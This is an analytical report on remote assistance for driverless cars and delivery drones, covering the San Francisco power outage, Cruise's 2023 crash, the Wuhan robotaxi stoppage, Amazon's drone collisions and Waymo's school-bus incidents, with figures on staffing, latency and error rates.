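An outage can also reduce the number of available agents. If the 20 agents worked in four equal offices and one office lost its connection, the other 15 agents could clear 1,800 requests an hour, which is less than normal demand. Waymo says in its letter to Senator Markey that work moves automatically to another site if one goes down and that it can deploy more agents. The automatic transfer helps only if agents at the other sites have time to spare.

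### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They can usually do this without help, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time they produced a "concentrated spike" in requests and then a backlog. A car waiting at an intersection for confirmation may block other traffic.

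According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It did not explain why the surge came so late. The sun had just set, which may have made the intersections harder for the cars to judge, but this is a guess.

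City records suggest the trouble began earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, describes a Waymo blocking traffic when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. The firefighters had to spend time moving it before other crews could get in. Dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline at about 3 p.m.

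Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo reported that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or about two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both mistakenly described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total and possibly much longer, but Waymo has not published how long each one lasted.

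After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

### What the stalled cars did to emergency services

SFMTA counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking riders, presumably because suspending the service didn't clear cars already stuck, and cars returning to a depot still had to cross dark intersections.

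An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called about that car was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the city first told driverless car companies to avoid the area. Seven incidents involved blocked buses or trams, one of which was delayed 41 minutes.

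On the day of the power cut, dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. They also received about 40% more emergency calls than usual. The power cut thus overloaded both the hotline and the remote assistants, but California's rule requiring calls to be answered within 30 seconds covers only the hotline.

SFMTA says it can't cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut. It also says its count is too low because staff were busy with the emergency and didn't report everything.

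Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. Waymo's own account supports most of this, since the cars mostly worked as designed but relied on quick answers that the company could no longer give.

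Lost connections may also have played a part. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks. If so, some cars may have been unable to reach an assistant. Waymo blames only the volume of requests. If Waymo is right, more assistants on duty at 5 p.m. would have shortened the stops.

More remote agents might not have shortened every delay. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. If six cars are stopped in a line, helping the third is useless until the first two have moved. Agents who take requests one at a time, in order of arrival, could therefore be busy without clearing the street.

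### Lost connections at Cruise and in Wuhan

Cruise's cars also stopped in groups in San Francisco, but the reported causes were connection problems. Wired reported that nearly 60 of them stopped over about 90 minutes one night in June 2022, after losing contact with a company server. In August 2023, around ten Cruise cars blocked streets in North Beach, and the company blamed a large event that had strained the mobile network. Days earlier, the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) had warned state regulators that growing interference from driverless cars would "undermine already stretched resources".

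Cruise later said it was overstaffed with remote assistants, but the extra staff would not have helped on either night because they could not reach the cars.

The largest reported stoppage outside the United States happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Baidu had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. CarExpert says the stoppage lasted about two hours and that reports linked at least three road accidents to it.

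Some passengers reached help much more easily than others. One, quoted by the Chinese news site FintecDaily (2026), saw a message promising staff within five minutes. After waiting ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, was told the network had failed, and got out. Another said that the car's emergency calls kept cutting off and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts, according to the technology news site Ifeng Tech (2026).

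Baidu had not published the cause by early September. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation for so many cars stopping at once. This fits the message about the network, but a fault in the cars' software or in Baidu's servers could also look like a network problem to a passenger.

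If the connection did fail, China's limit of three cars per safety officer could not have prevented the stoppage. At least 34 officers would have been in charge of 100 stalled cars, unable to connect to any of them. More staff could still have answered passengers' phone calls and sent people to the cars.

The accidents are also evidence against the claim that a car without an operator only causes delay, since other drivers can hit a car stopped on a fast road at night. Baidu's design may carry more of this risk than Waymo's, whose cars are supposed to find a suitable place to stop even without a connection.

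Chinese regulators responded by suspending new permits for autonomous vehicles, and Baidu's service in Wuhan also stopped (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). By July the authorities were allowing robotaxis again (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, 2026). In August Baidu's cars returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan.

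A mandatory national standard that was awaiting approval in June addresses the cause more directly than a staffing limit. According to a column published by Ifeng Tech in July, the standard would require the car's own system to respond sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, without leaving the problem to the remote assistant. Aurora already requires something similar of its trucks.

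### Two drones and one crane

Drones that share a route can encounter the same obstacle. In Tolleson, Arizona, workers put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8 a.m. on 1 October 2025. Amazon's ground crews normally checked the area for obstructions twice a day, but the first check that day, at about 6:58, took place before the crane went up. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet.

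The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03, about 150 feet from the crane, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent copy of federal crash records, shows that the second drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes later, at 9:56:25. It hit the same crane, and Amazon lost contact with it at 9:58:08. Nobody was hurt.

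Holding departures would probably have prevented the second collision, because that drone was still at its base when the first one disappeared. This would have required no quick reactions or flying skill. The federal accounts don't give the number of drones per pilot or the time at which Amazon's staff learned of the first crash. But a pilot responsible for just these two drones could have made the same mistake by treating the lost signal as one drone's problem. Automatically closing a route when a drone vanishes on it would work at any ratio of drones to pilots. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the collisions and planned to resume them a day later, after an internal review, according to *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025).

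A software fault can leave even less for an operator to do. Two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024 because their sensors misread rain as the ground and the drones shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up. Investigators found that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain (DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025)). A fall from 200 feet takes about three and a half seconds, so the useful human decision is to ground every drone with that software after the first crash.

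If a whole fleet lost its connection or its traffic service, each drone would have to land on its own. According to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an MK30 does this after a failure by switching to vertical flight, scanning for a clear landing spot and coming down. A team collects it later. This is better than asking one person to choose 100 landing spots, because no drone has to wait in the air for a pilot.

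The queue then forms on the ground. If 100 drones landed across a city and five crews each took half an hour to recover one, the last drone would lie in somebody's garden or car park for ten hours. Drones that flew home would all arrive together. With ten landing pads and one minute per landing, the last would need enough battery to wait about ten minutes. Automatic landing must also keep drones from choosing the same spot, which is harder if the service that separates them has failed. There seems to be no public account of a large delivery fleet losing service all at once, so little evidence from real emergencies supports these procedures.

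### Staffing for the worst hour

A ratio rule would require more staff, which is only one of the possible remedies. The table shows how large a surge operators could handle at each ratio before a lasting backlog formed, for the fleet of 1,000 robotaxis and 30 seconds per request.

| Cars per agent | Agents on duty | Share of time busy on a normal day | Largest surge, compared with normal demand |
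|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 83% | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 50 | 33% | 3 times |
| 5 | 200 | 8% | 12 times |
| 3 | 334 | 5% | 20 times |

Surges are a better argument for California's abandoned limit of five than ordinary days are. A company with 200 agents could have absorbed a surge far larger than the tripling in the example, but on a normal day its agents would be idle 92% of the time.

On-call staff cost less but arrive late. If extra agents needed 15 minutes to log in, more than 460 of the 1,000 cars would already be standing still by the time they started. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors in March 2026 that it can add assistants as demand rises and that it had improved staffing for major incidents. It gave no numbers and, according to SFCTA, declined to say when it would have enough capacity for faster responses.

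### Fewer requests and fewer cars

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests its cars send. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and with that context the cars need fewer confirmations to cross dark intersections. In the example, cutting requests by two thirds would bring demand back to normal without adding agents.

The fix removes a check that Waymo once considered worth having. Its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, which is some evidence that they can manage without the check, but Waymo hasn't published how many of those crossings followed a confirmation. The fix also applies only to power cuts. An earthquake might combine dark signals with debris, broken roads and crowds, and the cars would then need help with new problems.

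A fleet-wide command lets staff make one decision instead of answering hundreds of separate requests. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. Early warning matters because the backlog grows fastest at the start. In the example, 380 cars are standing after ten minutes and almost 600 after 55 minutes, the time Waymo took to suspend service after the surge began. However, a fleet-wide command needs a working connection and enough empty kerb for the cars to park.

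Zoox says it makes fewer robotaxis available when its operators are busy, which also reduces the demand on them. With requests at three times their normal rate, 20 agents could keep up with at most 400 cars, and the fleet would have to shrink to about 330 to restore the three-second wait. If cars left the road as their trips ended, this would work well when requests build up over an afternoon, as they did in San Francisco. It would work badly in a failure like Wuhan's, because a car stopped in a traffic lane stays there even if riders can't book it. Zoox hasn't said how quickly it can remove cars.

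A ratio rule doesn't require any of this. It might even discourage the first step, since a company that must employ one agent for every five cars anyway gains less by reducing how often the cars need help.

### Crews on the street

Some cars need a person to come and fetch them. On 20 December, about one stop in 25 required this, for a total of 64 retrievals. Ten crews, each taking half an hour per car, would need more than three hours to fetch them all, even on clear roads.

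Roads are unlikely to be clear when many cars need help at once. On 4 July 2026, before San Francisco's evening fireworks, several Waymos ran out of battery and traffic kept the tow trucks away. Clearing the cars took two hours, according to The Star's account of a letter from the city's emergency department. Waymo replied that the jams had several causes and that its crews had worked with the city. More remote assistants could hardly have helped, because a car with a flat battery can't move. Crews posted nearby beforehand might have reached the cars sooner, and a rule sending cars to charge before the streets filled up might have kept them from running out of battery.

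A ratio of remote operators to vehicles doesn't include these crews. San Francisco's broader proposal, in its filing with the utilities regulator, would require every company to have an emergency plan that grows with its fleet, practise the plan with local agencies, and disclose where and for how long its cars stop. Koopman similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that a company can handle an earthquake. Waymo disagrees, and told the regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for new passenger-service rules to address, partly because it had already identified the improvements it needed.

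Waymo may well have fixed the problem with dark traffic signals, but it had also expected its earlier checks to work. A tabletop exercise would show whether its managers know whom to call. To test whether the agents can cope, a company would have to send them several times the normal number of simulated requests, without warning, and measure how long the cars wait.

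## Whether the operator's answer makes the machine safer

A company could pass that test and still run unsafe cars, because a prompt answer can come after the harm is done or be wrong. Investigators have documented both. In San Francisco in October 2023, remote staff connected to a Cruise robotaxi within five seconds of a collision, but the car was already dragging a pedestrian. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote agent answered the car's query incorrectly.

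### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her back into the Cruise car's path, and fled.

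Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the report with California's utilities regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but they focused mainly on what Cruise had told regulators and did not assess the safety of its cars. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timings from both reports. In the table, zero is the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

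| Seconds | What happened on the street | Remote staff in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman | Not connected |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it | Not connected |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact | Not connected |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Not connected |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | Not connected |
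| By 5 | The car is still moving | Connected to video and audio |
| 5.8 | The software registers wheel slip and begins to slow the car | Connected |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | Connected |

While trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and might have gone on for 100 feet if her legs had not made a wheel slip. The manoeuvre was pointless because, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, which a location error kept the software from recognising.

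When Cruise released the findings, it wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman disagrees, because Exponent's analysis shows that the car could have missed her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Remote staff could not have helped the car avoid her, since there were only 0.78 seconds to act.

### What remote staff could have changed

The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second before moving again, which was too short for anyone to intervene. It sent the control room a three-second clip of the impact. The car had already begun to pull over by the time the clip reached the assistants' screens (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*). Once staff connected to the live video, they had about four seconds to understand the scene and send a command to stop the car, if they had such a command.

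Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. More assistants would have made no difference, because this car got its connection almost at once and was already moving.

Someone already watching the car's live video would have had a better chance of stopping it in time. Suppose that person took 1.5 seconds to react, and the video and the stop command together took 0.3 seconds to travel. The command would have arrived at 1.8 seconds, just before the car moved off. But a monitor who divided their time equally among ten cars would have had only a one in ten chance of looking at the right one. To be sure of catching a moment like this, Cruise would have needed a monitor for every car, which would have cancelled most of the saving from having no driver.

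Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again, because its software had recently tracked a pedestrian who then disappeared. Under that rule, the number of available assistants would matter, because the car would block its lane until one of them had checked the scene. The assistant would also need to see more than a three-second clip that ended with the impact.

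Waymo says an alert reaches staff in about 100 milliseconds, but its cars pull over after a collision without waiting for approval. The company's letter to Senator Markey doesn't describe any check for a person under the car. Waymo's software may well be better than Cruise's at detecting someone there, but if it misses them, Waymo's remote staff would be in much the same position as Cruise's were.

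Remote staff can still help after such a crash by calling an ambulance, keeping the car where it is and telling the rest of the company what happened. Cruise failed at the last of these. According to notes in the Quinn Emanuel report, the assistants saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood", heard bumps and saw that the car was already pulling over. Koopman concludes that they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. This is uncertain because Cruise had laid off two of the operators before Quinn Emanuel could interview them, so the lawyers relied on a colleague's notes. In any case, the staff managing the crisis learned of the dragging only early the next morning, when they reviewed the full video.

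Later that day, a Cruise representative phoned California's utilities regulator. According to a declaration in the regulator's file (2023), he said that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, but did not mention that it had dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. An official who heard only this would reasonably have assumed that remote assistance had worked as a safeguard.

### The school bus in Austin

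The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the sequence of events. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving east on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic to stop, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

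An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles had already gone past, and another followed the Waymo. There was no crash.

The NTSB hasn't explained the agent's mistake. The agent may have had a poor view of the lights, or may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that they were off. The wording may also have contributed, because it combines two questions: whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. The NTSB also hasn't published how long the agent took to reply or how many requests were waiting, so it is unclear whether workload was a factor.

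If nobody had answered, the car might have stayed put until the bus folded in its stop arms. If so, the agent's answer made the car less safe. But Waymo's software had also driven past buses by itself. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), describes an August 2025 software release that sometimes made cars set off again too soon. The software calculated that the car might be in the bus's way and moved it to let the bus through. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, two months before the Austin incident.

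The update doesn't seem to have ended the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query on 9 November into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents came after it. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* reports another in Austin on 25 March, and says Waymo had refused the district's request to suspend its fleet while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

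The NTSB's account describes an agent's answer only for the 12 January incident. If agents also answered wrongly in the other cases, Waymo should review their training and the wording of the questions it asks them. If agents weren't involved in those cases, Waymo should fix the software, because hiring more agents wouldn't make children at bus stops safer.

### Why the car didn't catch the mistake

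Every company that answered Senator Edward J. Markey said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Waymo's assurance, however, was only that its system refuses unsafe "path suggestions", and the agent in Michigan was answering a question about a bus, not suggesting a path.

A car's sensors can detect an obstacle in a suggested path, but distance measurements can't establish whether taking that path is legal. A school bus's stop arm on the far side of a five-lane road doesn't block the car, but driving past it is illegal even when the road looks clear, because a child might run out. To catch the operator's wrong answer, the car would have had to recognise the bus's signals itself, which was the task it had referred to the operator.

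The same split appears in the recall report, where Waymo writes that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions "remained fully functional" as its cars drove past buses. In an earlier incident described by NHTSA, a Waymo steered around the front corner of a bus to avoid hitting it, then, within a few seconds, illegally drove past the bus's extended stop arm.

Accepting the answer was not in itself unreasonable. If a car estimates a 60% chance that a bus's signals are on, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time, a "No" should lower the estimate to about 1.5%. The estimate would have to start at 99% for a "No" to leave it at 50%, and a car with an estimate that high has little reason to send the question. A car that routinely overruled its agents on such questions would gain nothing from having them.

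A car that mistakenly waits for a bus with its signals off loses a few seconds, but one that mistakenly passes a bus with its signals on may hit a child. The software could therefore require more evidence before the car moves, such as seeing the stop arm fold in or getting the same answer from two agents. If each agent were wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 questions. The true rate would be higher, since a dirty camera or a badly worded question could mislead both. Asking two agents would also double the staff time for these questions, so a company that did it widely could cover fewer cars with the same number of people.

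On 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo declined to tell Markey about any crashes or near misses involving remote assistance. The NTSB published its account of the incident two weeks later.

### Delay in remote driving and in advice

Markey's office also suggested that a slow connection might have given the agent outdated information. Latency here means the time data takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator, excluding the operator's thinking time. The table gives the one-way latencies the companies provided to Markey or his staff. A dash means Markey's office reported no figure.

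| Company | Typical delay, milliseconds | Worst case, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 to the vehicle | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. Worst-case times would be more useful for judging safety, but only May Mobility and Zoox supplied them.

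Delay is a serious problem for remote driving because the video shows the driver where the car was a moment earlier. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, half a second plus the driver's reaction time passes between an event on the street and the car's response. In that half second, a car travels about seven feet at 10 mph and 22 feet at 30 mph. The driver also sees the effect of each steering movement late, and so tends to overcorrect. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

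Latency matters most for Tesla, which gave Markey no figure for it. In its letter of 26 March 2026, Tesla also didn't answer the question about crashes, although two of its five known collisions under remote driving had already happened. Its 10 mph limit keeps the distance a car travels during a delay short. The public accounts don't establish whether delay caused any of the five collisions. The hidden tree stump in Houston suggests that the driver couldn't see enough, which a faster connection wouldn't fix.

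A tenth of a second of delay makes very little difference when an agent is giving advice. If an agent takes five seconds to look at a scene and answer, an extra 100 milliseconds in each direction lengthens the exchange by 4%. The average three-second wait in the queue for the pool of 20 agents described earlier adds 15 times as much delay as moving those agents from the United States to Asia.

Advice can still go out of date over the full five seconds. If a bus switched on its lights after the agent had looked at the picture, the reply would be wrong when it arrived, even though the agent had made no mistake. Waymo and Zoox say their cars check advice against current conditions. That should work for a cyclist who has moved into the car's path, but less well for signals the car can't read. In Austin, the stop arms were still extended as the car drove past, so a picture 150 milliseconds old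 would have shown almost the same thing.

Markey's office also argues that companies concede the danger of delay by designing cars to pull over when the connection is too slow. The companies do concede that a car may need information it can't get. But they also promise that a car will pull over when no operator is available, so the design supports their case as long as the car can find a safe place to stop.

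### Agents without US licences

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office found no other company among the seven that uses remote assistants abroad. The office objects that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American road rules, that foreign sites increase delay, and that they may fall outside US data-protection law.

Waymo replies that these agents never drive. They must have clean driving records, pass drug tests and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. The company trains them on local road rules and recertifies all its agents every six months. Its US team handles collisions and other complex emergencies. Waymo also argues that delay depends more on the route through the network than on physical distance, and points out that its two American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart.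 Markey's office answers that overseas latency is still two thirds higher. This is true, but for the reasons above the difference hardly matters for giving advice.

The licence is a better argument, since agents influence what cars do on American roads, but it is a weak test of the knowledge they need. A driver can get a Michigan licence without knowing Texas law, so agents in both countries depend on the company's training for local rules. Many of the questions require no legal knowledge. The question in Austin was about what was visible, and anyone who knew what an American school bus looks like could have answered it from a clear picture. Motional has made exceptions for a few agents who can't get a licence because of a physical disability, which seems sensible because their job is to interpret a scene.

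The only wrong answer that investigators have described in detail came from Michigan, not the Philippines. Half the agents work in each country, so a single mistake had about an even chance of coming from the United States if both groups were equally reliable. It therefore doesn't show that American agents are worse. Waymo already measures whether its agents' answers are correct, and it could settle much of the dispute by publishing error rates for each site on the same types of question.

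### Waymo's crash record

The school bus violations are worrying, but they don't cancel out Waymo's 90% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. However, the 90% figure covers 127 million miles. At more than four million miles a week, the fleet has probably driven farther than that since Waymo's letter in February, so newer data could differ.

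Because remote agents were available throughout those miles, we can't tell from the record how much they contributed. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over some distance, and Waymo's cars had ten. If the agents' answers prevented two crashes and caused one, the cars would have had 11 without those answers. If the answers prevented 30 and caused one, the cars would have had 39 without them. The published result would be a 90% reduction in both cases, but only the second would be a strong reason to require minimum staffing.

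Crash rates also leave out many mistakes that agents can make. They wouldn't include the Austin incident, or a car that followed a mistaken answer and blocked an ambulance without touching it.

Even wrong answers that cause crashes could be hard to detect in fleet-wide totals. If agents answered one request for every 28 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would need about 143,000 answers a week. Agents who were right 99.9% of the time would then give 143 wrong answers a week, many of them about harmless matters such as whether a cabin is clean. If one wrong answer in 10,000 led to a serious crash, there would be one such crash about every 16 months, probably too few to noticeably change the fleet's overall crash rate.

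Companies could measure the agents' contribution more directly. A second agent could answer a sample of the same requests without seeing the first agent's replies, and a senior reviewer could settle any disagreements. Engineers could then replay each scene in simulation with no answer, the right answer and a wrong answer, and count how often the car did something dangerous in each case.

Much of this checking already happens inside the companies. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, May Mobility searches its records for sessions that agents could have handled better, and Waymo immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes until they retrain. None of the letters to Markey gives an error rate. Companies could also sort audited answers by how busy the agent was. If accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99.8% in the busiest hours, when the most cars need help, the error rate would double.
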